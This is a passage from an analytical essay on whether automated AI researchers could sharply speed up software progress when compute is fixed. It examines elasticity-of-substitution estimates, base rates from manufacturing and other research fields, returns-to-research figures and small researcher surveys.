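If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the number of near-frontier experiments won't limit them. Greenblatt thinks the opposing view requires small experiments to lose their value very quickly, which he finds implausible. By analogy, he guesses that improvements evolution made in rat brains also worked fairly well in human brains.

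Davidson answers that compute can impose a hard limit only if there is some loss of this kind. Past a certain point, an experiment a tenth as large must teach researchers only about a tenth as much. Otherwise, they could always avoid the limit by running more, smaller experiments. He doubts, for example, that researchers could have developed tool use or training from human feedback with models as weak as GPT-2.

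Another participant in the discussion, who has no first-hand knowledge of a frontier company, guesses that companies usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final run's size, because so many ideas disappoint in larger models.

Greenblatt replies that a strong version of this view implies that almost none of today's methods would matter for much larger future systems, because findings wouldn't survive a tenfold or hundredfold increase in scale. Yet researchers still use methods they first tried in far smaller systems, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The participant accepts that old gains accumulate, but says that each further gain takes more resources.

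The two positions are closer than they appear. Some methods carry over and others appear only at scale, so small experiments are partly informative. For AutomatedCorp, the question is whether more labour can make them more so. Whitfill and Wu's formula includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate. If AI researchers could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the frontier size as people learn from runs a hundredth of that size, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Human researchers have had little time to work on such methods compared with AutomatedCorp's fifty years.

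Greenblatt finds one form of saturation somewhat plausible, in which more compute always speeds up research but extra labour can multiply the pace only up to some maximum, whatever the compute. This could happen if larger experiments were always better than more small ones and researchers eventually couldn't improve their design. He finds it odd that extra labour would then become useless even at a company that kept adding compute in proportion to its labour. Davidson doesn't find this odd, but he agrees that such a limit is unlikely to hold research back before it is ten times faster.

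### Four laboratories from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how strongly companies shift between inputs when prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a balanced company increases its compute per employee by σ%. The substitution parameter follows from ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so a σ of 1 corresponds to Cobb-Douglas, and a σ below 1 means that fixed compute sets a ceiling. Their equation for raw compute is

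log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute).

The constant can differ between companies, so a company that always uses unusually many chips per employee doesn't distort the slope. The equation for near-frontier experiments also includes the size of each year's training runs.

The estimate of σ is 2.58 for raw compute, with a standard error of 0.34, and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments. When Whitfill and Wu also simulate errors in their data, the standard errors grow to 0.66 and 0.42. Two of these larger standard errors either side of each estimate gives a range of about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier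 experiments.

These results imply very different forecasts. If labour's weight is 45%, AutomatedCorp would be about 150 times faster than NormalCorp at a σ of 2.58, but no faster at a σ of zero. Even the top of the second range, 0.7, only matches the estimate for American manufacturing that Forethought cites as a reason to expect a low ceiling.

#### Why the estimates point in opposite directions

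The same history can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much compute per employee. Its compute per employee has changed by more than the price, so σ is log 100 / log 10, or 2.

Now suppose that its training runs have grown a thousandfold. Each near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee, so σ is 0.5. The company's spending is the same in both calculations, but compute looks like a good substitute for labour in the first and a poor substitute in this one.

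Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which formula is correct. Their data are better suited to the one that uses raw compute. But adding the size of training runs to the equation changes the estimate enormously, which shouldn't happen if that formula is right. In an earlier post they leaned towards the formula that uses near-frontier experiments for this reason, but noted that the test could mislead if both formulas were wrong.

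#### What the data leave out

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of it for each company and year, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu later found a much smaller share for training. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings covered parts of 2024 and 2025. Part of the gap comes from what counts as training, since laboratories also train many models they never release.

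A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio stays the same over time, because it changes only the constant in the equation. A ratio that drifts can distort the estimate. In the invented example, if research's share of compute had fallen tenfold over the period, true research compute per employee would have risen 10 times instead of 100, and σ would be 1 instead of 2.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the estimate for near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. That ratio is fixed at one third in the data, so the number can't vary, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, and once it is accounted for, only the number of employees is left to explain. The near-zero estimate then mostly reflects that companies didn't employ fewer people as wages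 rose relative to the price of compute. This is weak evidence about whether more researchers could make better use of a fixed number of experiments.

Other inputs are also rough. The staff numbers include people in operations and product teams. DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts supplied reliable pay data for some years, but the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu guessed which chips each company used, and they carried over the previous year's training compute when a company released no major model. The data cover only 27 company-years from four companies, and with so few companies the usual way of calculating errors tends to understate them.

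Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different choices. The table gives σ with the standard error that allows for uncertainty in the data.

| Data used | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 ± 0.66 | −0.10 ± 0.42 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 ± 0.63 | −0.77 ± 0.57 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 ± 0.45 | −0.13 ± 0.42 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 ± 0.81 | −0.01 ± 0.42 |
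| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 ± 0.12 | −0.13 ± 0.16 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar. But for raw compute, the estimate in the last row is below 1, which implies a ceiling, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to exclude 1. At a σ of 0.89, ρ is −0.12, and AutomatedCorp would be about 10 times faster than NormalCorp if labour's weight is 45%. A different way of calculating the price of a chip therefore cuts the predicted speed-up from about 150 times to about 10 times. The estimates for near-frontier experiments vary less, but every row relies on the same fixed ratio.

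The comparison may also be distorted if researchers become better at using chips. Companies may then both pay them more and give them more compute, and the equation would wrongly treat the extra compute as a response to higher wages. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using general wages for skilled workers in each company's area, which one laboratory's research methods shouldn't affect. The estimates were then 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments, so this distortion doesn't explain the disagreement.

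#### What more staff can't show about faster staff

The study treats all employees alike. It can show how companies trade off chips against people they can hire, but no company in the data could hire people who think fifty times faster. Extra staff and chips could be poor substitutes for each other even if faster or more capable researchers could save a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu accepted this objection when a reader raised it.

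The data also cover gradual changes, whereas AutomatedCorp's labour arrives all at once. Forethought notes that studies over longer periods usually find higher values of ρ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent methods that suit them. For AI research, this would mean a small speed-up straight after automation and a larger one once the AI researchers had reorganised the work. Forethought thinks this reorganisation might take only days or weeks.

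Whitfill and Wu estimated σ mainly to find out whether a feedback loop could sustain itself with fixed compute. In their model, it can't when σ is below 1, unless progress would also explode with human researchers alone, which they consider fairly implausible. A reader pointed out that better software lets both experiments and AI researchers run on less compute, so both inputs could grow on the same chips. They agreed, but only for raw compute. If the largest training runs grow along with efficiency, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

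### What has changed since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a better estimate since. Cunningham and eight co-authors, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and list no other study of how well labour replaces experiment compute. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited the 2025 paper for the possibility of a bottleneck and left the question to later research.

Cunningham and colleagues think the formula that combines people, AI systems and experiments is unclear, because nobody knows enough about how more intelligence improves research. They try to avoid relying on that formula. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration requires only an estimate of how much a small improvement in AI raises research output at the current level. This simplification is sensible for their purpose, but it isn't enough for a forecast about AutomatedCorp. AutomatedCorp has hundreds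 or thousands of times as much labour as NormalCorp, so the forecast depends on how research output changes across that whole range.

They ask laboratories to publish their spending on experiments over time and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. These figures would show whether compute's share changes as the ratio of compute to labour changes. That ratio is likely to change a lot, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this total includes the compute used to serve users.

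Spending has also become harder to interpret, because some compute now runs AI systems that do researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025 and considered 2024 a borderline case. In later years, a company that pays for chips to run AI researchers is buying labour, even if its accounts list the cost under compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use this way.

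Compute's share of research spending depends on whether compute that runs AI researchers counts as labour, and Anthropic's 2025 spending shows how large the difference could be. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for serving users. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. If all of that paid for research staff, compute's share of research spending would be 59%. The true share is higher because some of the money went elsewhere. If a fifth of the research compute ran AI researchers, as Greenblatt assumes for AutomatedCorp, counting that fifth as labour would lower the 59% to 47%.

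## Using base rates from other research communities

The records of four AI companies are about as consistent with a low ceiling on the speed-up as with no ceiling. Economists and computer scientists have longer records for factories, computer chips and older kinds of software, so forecasters often borrow a number from one of those fields. The number helps only if it measures what they are trying to forecast, under roughly similar conditions.

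### How to build the estimate

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AutomatedCorp could work in five steps:

1. Write down the quantity wanted, which here is how much faster software progress becomes when research labour grows about 2,500-fold and experiment compute stays the same.
2. List the classes of cases that might supply it before looking at any results, because it is tempting to keep only the classes with a welcome answer.
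3. Drop any class whose records leave out the input that labour works with, such as machinery or chips. If a field doubled both its staff and its equipment, the growth in its output doesn't show what the extra staff achieved.
4. Find out how far the ratio of labour to that input varied.
5. Adjust for each known difference from AI research in writing, then widen the range for the differences nobody can measure.

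Forecasters have mainly taken base rates from industrial production, research in other technical fields, and earlier automation of research work, but none of these sources passes all five steps.

### Workers and machines in manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for American manufacturing in 2014. The corresponding ρ is 1 − 1/0.7, or −0.43, which Forethought rounds to −0.4. Epoch AI concludes that if AI research had the same elasticity, a feedback loop driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

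Epoch AI doesn't show its arithmetic, so this is a reconstruction. With compute fixed, r (the returns to research) is proportional to labour's weight in the production function. If that weight starts at 50% and ρ = −0.43, a tenfold increase in labour lowers it to 27%, so r falls by nearly half. In any loop where r started below about 1.85, it is then below the threshold of 1.

That result concerns how long progress keeps accelerating, so a forecaster can accept it and still expect a substantial speed-up. With equal weights and the same ρ, AutomatedCorp would be about 4 times as fast as NormalCorp, so it would make an ordinary year's tenfold gain in three months.

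Manufacturing passes the third step because these studies record both workers and machinery. But Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, reports second-hand that other estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. Using those values in the earlier calculation for AutomatedCorp gives a speed-up of 1.8 for −1.2 and 11 for −0.15.

Manufacturing fails the fourth step because the variation in these studies is typically only twofold, or one doubling, whereas AutomatedCorp's labour grows by more than eleven doublings.

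#### Adjusting the manufacturing figure

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The factory data, like the records of AI companies, cover extra workers but not faster or more capable ones, and he expects speed and talent to run into bottlenecks less than extra staff do. Researchers also have options with no obvious equivalent in a washing machine factory, such as running an experiment at a small fraction of full size and extrapolating from it.

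He also argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend heavily on compute. It might find better ways to combine existing models, generate better training data, or learn more from small experiments. Each route has its own ρ, and the laboratory will choose the best one. This is a fair criticism of any figure taken from a single production process, but the route with the best ρ may yield only limited gains. If researchers double a model's value through better prompting, without any large experiments, and then run out of similar ideas, they will again have to wait for more chips.

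In principle, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and replace the chips. Nobody could do this in practice, but it means a strict ceiling can't hold for unlimited labour. Davidson therefore takes values of ρ very close to zero as seriously as the published estimates. He also relies on Jones's explanation of why substitution gets easier over time.

These adjustments lead Davidson to his preferred range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, or 9 to 23 times the normal pace for AutomatedCorp. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone produces five orders of magnitude of progress within a year.

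Davidson's adjustments all point the same way, but at least one difference between manufacturing and research points the other way. When two researchers make the same discovery, the second adds no new discovery, unlike a factory worker who builds a second identical washing machine. Forethought's formulas discount extra staff to allow for this, but the size of the discount is a separate guess. It seems safer to keep the manufacturing figure inside the range, which then runs from −0.43 to 0, or from about 4 to 23 times the normal pace. Only the bottom of that range comes from factory data. The top is an inside view, because it comes from Davidson's view of how AI research works.

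### Returns to research in other fields

Forecasters also borrow estimates of r. Because r describes the feedback loop and not the initial speed-up, these estimates can't answer the question in the first step. They are still worth working through, because using them to make a forecast for fixed compute requires judging how much labour can do alone.

Forethought collects estimates for several technical fields, many of them by Epoch AI. The figure for the whole economy comes from Epoch AI's reading of a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb.

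| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

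Bloom and his co-authors showed that research productivity has fallen in one industry after another. In their best-known example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hardware still has the highest r in the table because that 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. At an r of 5, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before, whereas at the economy's r of 0.3, each doubling of output would take ten times as much.

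Economists would correct the 0.3 in opposite directions. The calculation behind it attributes all productivity growth to research, but Epoch AI estimates that research accounted for only about half of that growth in the United States since 1988, which would roughly halve the figure. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, describes later work by Fort and co-authors, who find that firms get, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than before, and turn ideas into growth about as well. Some other trend, common to all firms, has slowed their growth. If so, the aggregate figures understate what research achieves.

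The estimate of r = 4 for algorithms in general is also fragile. Forethought divides the median rate of improvement, 28% a year, by the growth of the computing workforce, about 7% a year. But close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year. The median falls near the edge of the stagnant group, so with slightly more stagnant families in the sample, the same method would have given an r near zero. For the fastest quarter, it gives about 10 or more.

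None of these estimates can tell us whether labour is near saturation, because researchers in these fields also had better computers every year.

#### Newer estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r again for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but they are very uncertain, with considerable probability on both sides of 1.

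Counting papers misses work that crosses between fields. For example, language models commonly use a design feature called residual connections, in large part because of work in computer vision. The measure of progress is also rough, because Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for each field instead of a yearly series.

They therefore also tried growth rates from OpenAI, starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. As continuous annual rates, compute spending grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of training by 1.1 (about threefold a year). With compute's weight at 0.67,

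r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This method leaves out what OpenAI learned from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think university staff and compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

In Forethought's simulation of AI progress after full automation, Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it for AI systems improving AI with fixed hardware.

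| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts better training into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers. A company that can train twice as efficiently can build a more capable model, which may be worth more than twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With 1.7, the final r would be about 1.0, which is the threshold.

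The second raises r for methods such as fine-tuning, prompting and giving models tools, which the vision data leave out. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement, because these methods may soon reach diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

Ever larger machines also let researchers invent methods that nobody had been able to try before. To remove this benefit, Davidson and Houlden use measurements at a fixed level of ability. By this measure, OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis, which gives the factor of 9/16.

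The last adjustment assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and that r falls steadily to zero over that distance. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would reduce r by 30%.

The upward adjustments multiply r by almost 3 and the downward ones divide it by a little more than 3. The result is close to the starting estimate only because the adjustments nearly cancel, so it would be a mistake to treat 1.2 as a measurement that needed a small correction. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60% of the probability above 1.

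#### The adjustment for fixed compute

The factor of 0.75 for experiment compute matters most for saturation. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three, also to account for experiment compute. Both adjustments can be arithmetically correct, since the size of the cut depends on how much compute contributed to past progress.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, a cut of one quarter is correct if the supply of useful experiments previously grew a third as fast as labour in percentage terms. Davidson and Houlden think the supply grew slowly because training runs grew too. Of the five adjustments, the table changes only this one.

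| Past growth of useful experiments | Compute's weight | Cut for fixed compute | Final r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | none | 1.6 |
| A third as fast as labour | 1/2 | one quarter | 1.2 |
| As fast as labour | 1/2 | one half | 0.8 |
| As fast as labour | 2/3 | two thirds | 0.5 |

The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's cut. A forecaster can therefore go from predicting a self-sustaining loop to predicting one that fades without changing the base rate.

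If only near-frontier experiments matter, the historical record needs little correction, since researchers made progress without running many more of them. But if labour is a poor substitute for those experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's estimate suggests, extra labour would soon stop helping and r would fall anyway. The top row is favourable only if labour was responsible for past progress and can continue to produce it without more experiments. The vision data can't show whether labour can continue to do this.

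### Earlier automation of research

Machines have been taking over parts of researchers' work for a long time. Epoch AI points out that software libraries spare scientists much of the programming they used to do, language models now help with more of it, and laboratories have bought many kinds of labour-saving equipment. But scientific progress hasn't accelerated dramatically. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that research tasks depend strongly on each other, so speeding up some of them doesn't help much.

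*Hidden bottlenecks* are a reasonable explanation, but the cases must also pass the first step's test of an enormous increase in total labour. If machines take over a fraction of the work and do it instantly, the same staff can do 1/(1 − fraction) times as much research. Automating a fifth of the work raises total labour by a quarter. To match the 2,500-fold increase from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, machines would have to take over 99.96% of the work.

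We can put these smaller increases into the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights.

| Share of research work automated | Total labour | Pace at ρ = 0 (no ceiling) | Pace at ρ = −0.4 (ceiling of about 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.12 times | 1.12 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.38 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |

Past automation probably belongs near the top of the table. Several AI researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, roughly doubled their productivity while programming. If programming took 40% of their time, their total labour rose by 25% and the pace of software progress by about 12%, with or without a ceiling. Nobody could have noticed a 12% change, because estimates of yearly software progress, such as Ho's, are too uncertain to show it.

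Complete saturation would have produced no gain, so these cases are slightly relevant to it. But an observer who can't distinguish a 12% gain from none can't treat the absence of a visible acceleration as evidence for saturation. The baseline is also uncertain, because discoveries may have been getting harder to find. If so, steady progress could reflect a real gain from new tools that prevented a slowdown.

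A better record would measure the quantities in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, including how much the tasks that machines didn't take over slowed research. But it would show only bottlenecks within research labour, and AutomatedCorp's bottleneck may be compute. Epoch AI concedes that its examples don't directly show how well research effort as a whole can replace experiments.

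A similar limit applies to forecasts based on the wider history of automation. Jones and Tonetti fit a model of economic growth to that history and find that automation speeds up growth only slowly. In their model, output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The effect is slow because people, who improve slowly, still do some of the tasks, and those tasks limit overall growth. AutomatedCorp has no such tasks, so its situation lies outside the history they used to fit the model.

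### How the choice of class decides the answer

Forecasters who disagree about automated research have tended to use different evidence. Epoch AI drew on manufacturing and expects a software-driven loop to fade before a tenfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden used recent data from machine learning and give about a 60% chance that software progress alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They contrast their approach with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In 2013 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

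These classes differ in their conditions as well as their results. Human evolution had a vast number of trials but no researchers. In economic growth, labour and capital both increased. Chess programs improved while programmers got faster computers. No class combines a thousandfold increase in thinking with unchanged means of testing ideas, so each author has to explain why the class resembles AI research in the ways that matter, and the conclusion depends mostly on that explanation.

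Calling the result an "outside view" can hide this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, objected in 2021 that people use the term for trend lines, analogies and deference to experts as well as for reference classes, and he advised them to name the method they mean. In this debate, the parameter from manufacturing is borrowed, the estimates of r are extrapolated trends, and past automation is an analogy. The payroll manager's colleague in the earlier example had better evidence, because she could count how many of ten similar projects ran late. Nobody in the debate has a comparable count of research communities whose labour multiplied while their equipment stayed the same.

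A forecaster can still favour some reference classes over others by asking what researchers need to test an idea. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) points out that testing in drug discovery and chip making requires physical processes, while almost every stage of software development happens inside a computer. An AI system can therefore repeat the whole software cycle thousands of times. This is a good reason to trust figures from software more than figures from pharmaceuticals. But frontier AI research is an unusual kind of software development, since a single test may occupy a sizeable share of a laboratory's chips. It probably lies somewhere between ordinary programming and a field with expensive physical equipment, and the vision and chess data come mostly from work with cheaper tests.

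### Counting researchers per instrument

Greenblatt and Lifland object to base rates because slow aliens could look up the same figures and draw the same conclusion from a very different position. This objection applies to every r in the table above and to a borrowed ρ used with equal weights, but not to a borrowed ρ combined with a weight that each species measures in its own research. It is still doubtful whether ρ is the same in AI research as in a factory.

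A survey of research fields could also record how many people share each instrument. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% more staff raises output by 8% in fields with four people per instrument, by 5% in fields with forty, and by 1% in fields with four thousand. NormalCorp has forty people for each near-frontier experiment if it can run a hundred such experiments a year, so its forecaster would estimate a 5% gain. The aliens have about one person for every six experiments, so they would estimate a gain of more than 8%. The objection doesn't apply to this base rate, because the two species would reach different conclusions from the same survey.

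A survey of other fields could also help show whether research labour saturates at forty people per experiment. Thousands of physicists share a single large detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If extra people still helped a great deal in such crowded fields, saturation at forty would look unlikely. AutomatedCorp would have the equivalent of 100,000 people per experiment, which is beyond any existing field, but the survey would cover about two of the 3.4 orders of magnitude between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

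The forecaster would first have to decide what counts as an instrument in AI research. If it is a chip, NormalCorp has 2,500 instruments per researcher and looks very short of people. If it is a near-frontier experiment, NormalCorp has between four and forty people per instrument. The two counts put the same company up to five orders of magnitude apart on the survey's scale, so the forecaster can't measure its position until someone settles the dispute about which input is scarce.

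Fields may also become crowded because extra researchers are unusually useful in them. Where ten researchers can learn everything an instrument has to offer, managers don't hire an eleventh, so the survey has no data on what the eleventh would have added. Its average for crowded fields would then overstate how much a typical field would gain from crowding.

One comparison by Epoch AI takes equipment into account. Among the areas of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. Compute could be driving the progress, or AI could have attracted money, chips and talented people at the same time, with the people producing most of the progress. Epoch AI accepts that this pattern can't show how strongly compute and researchers depend on each other. A more useful survey would look for fields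 whose staff grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to their equipment, such as a war, a wave of emigration or a sudden cut in salaries.

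## Surveys and experiments that vary labour or compute

Forecasters can study what a change in research labour would do by asking AI researchers to imagine the change or by making it in an experiment, without waiting for a war or a wave of emigration. Several small groups of researchers answered such questions in 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment yet, but AI agents that can do research have made it much cheaper to run.

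### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to consider its 900-fold scenario, in which a company has 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster. The interviewers asked how long the company would need to make the progress in AI capabilities that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. Some interviewees chose other periods.

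| Researcher | Answer | Speed-up of AI progress | Implied speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 | 2, rising to 5 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 | 39 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3, 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 | 19, falling to about 5 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to 5–10 | 5, rising to 9–19 |

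The last column converts the overall speed-up in AI progress into a speed-up in software progress. In the scenario, compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so only software progress speeds up. If software normally accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, the software speed-up is double the overall speed-up, minus 1. The geometric mean of the five answers (the fifth root of their product) is about 5, which converts to 9. Forethought doubles the 5 without subtracting 1 and reports 10.

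These answers span almost the full range of views on saturation. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, Researcher 1's first answer fits a ρ of −1, at which software progress can never more than double in speed. Researcher 3's answer is more than double the 15 that Forethought calculates for the same company with no ceiling.

An average of five such answers is very uncertain. Leaving out Researcher 3 lowers it from 5 to about 3.6. If Forethought had drawn the five researchers at random from all those at AI companies, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from roughly 2 to 14. But Forethought found them through its own professional networks, and it thinks they best represent people who expect fairly quick progress.

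The interviewers also asked about four separate gains: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of people and chips. Multiplying each person's answers and averaging across the five people gives 14 instead of 5. The higher figure depends even more on Researcher 3, whose answers multiply to at least 400. If the 14 includes all five people, the other four average at most about 6. Researcher 5's answers multiply to about 1.5, less than their direct answer of 3.

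The separate questions probably raise people's estimates, because the script lists possible ways around a shortage of compute and asks how much each would help, but doesn't list what could go wrong. The gains also overlap, since a better-designed experiment is often a smaller one with fewer bugs. Most of these answers concern only the experimental part of a project, so they aren't direct estimates of the speed-up of all research.

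The researchers' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Several said that coding time holds back small experiments, whereas researchers remove most bugs from large ones by trying them at small scale first. One thought fine-tuning, a stage of further training that takes little compute, was limited more by talent than by compute. A laboratory could therefore be close to saturation in its largest experiments but far from it in its smallest.

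None of the five answered a question about fixed compute. At recent rates, the number of chips grows many times over in ten years, so the long-run answers combine extra labour with far more compute. The answers for the shortest periods are closer to AutomatedCorp's situation, and their geometric mean is also about 5.

### From a tenth of the compute to a 21-fold speed-up

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report asking AI safety researchers on Slack how fast their research would go with a tenth of their present compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their present speed. It is based on five replies, one of which they counted twice because the respondent gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work.

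People who train frontier models use much more compute than safety researchers do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would leave them at 0.4 times their present speed, a 60% slowdown. The 21-fold speed-up is based on this guess, although Forethought's summary of the work mentions the 40% slowdown from the poll.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Researchers who think 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. If every tenfold cut in compute multiplies speed by 0.4, a thirtyfold cut multiplies it by 0.4^(log 30 / log 10). A footnote gives this as 0.22.
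2. Thirty times the thinking speed at 0.22 of the usual progress per hour makes research 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast.
3. Having 30 times as many researchers makes it another 3 times as fast, for a total of 21.

The footnote misstates the value its formula gives, which is 0.26. With that corrected, the results are 7.7 and 23. The choice of starting answer affects the results far more than this correction does.

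| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Where the figure comes from | Thinking 30 times faster | With 30 times the staff as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lowest reply in the poll | 2.8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | Guess for frontier researchers | 7.7 | 23 |
| 0.6 | Median reply | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | Highest reply, for theoretical work | 30 | 90 |

The factor of 3 for extra staff is also a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached it by brainstorming what the additional researchers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping them early. They give a range of 1.5 to 6, and changing only this factor within that range would put the corrected result anywhere from 12 to 46.

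### Why less compute is a good thing to ask about

Asking about less compute has an advantage over asking about SlowCorp, because the answer depends on whether labour is saturated. If chips alone set the pace, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips would progress a tenth as fast, even if it were exactly at a privileged point with an abrupt limit. Losing labour would slow that laboratory as much as one with plenty of room for more researchers, so asking about SlowCorp can't distinguish between them.

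The reason is that a tenfold cut in compute and a tenfold increase in labour change the ratio between the two in the same way. If research has constant returns to scale, then

speed-up from ten times the labour = 10 × speed with a tenth of the compute.

An answer of 0.1 means that extra labour would add nothing, and 0.4 means that ten times the labour would make research four times as fast. All five respondents answered 0.2 or higher, so none described research as saturated, but they were talking about safety research. Asking a few dozen people who train frontier models the same question would be more useful than adjusting these five replies any further.

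A single answer still can't show how returns change at higher levels. Step 1 of the calculation rules out a ceiling by assuming that each tenfold cut in compute has the same effect. In the constant-elasticity formula, an answer of 0.4 fits both a ρ of zero and a ρ of −0.4. With 900 times the labour and the usual discount for duplicated work, a ρ of zero gives a speed-up of about 26, while a ρ of −0.4 gives about 12.

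The Slack poll also asked about ten times more compute, and the median reply was a speed-up of only 1.18. If every tenfold change had the same effect, the median of 0.6 for a tenth of the compute would imply about 1.7 for ten times more. Taken literally, the two medians fit a ρ of about −0.57 and a compute weight of only 12%. Although that ρ suggests severe saturation, the low weight means that 900 times the labour would still give a speed-up of about 24. Six people are too few to support figures this precise, but the calculation shows why a survey should ask about changes in both directions.

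A larger Twitter poll, with 185 respondents, asked only about more compute. About a quarter expected to work less than 20% faster with ten times as much compute, and 37% expected to work more than twice as fast. Some of this spread presumably reflects different kinds of research, since someone who proves theorems and someone who trains large models could give different answers and both be right.

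### Better colleagues and estimates that overlap

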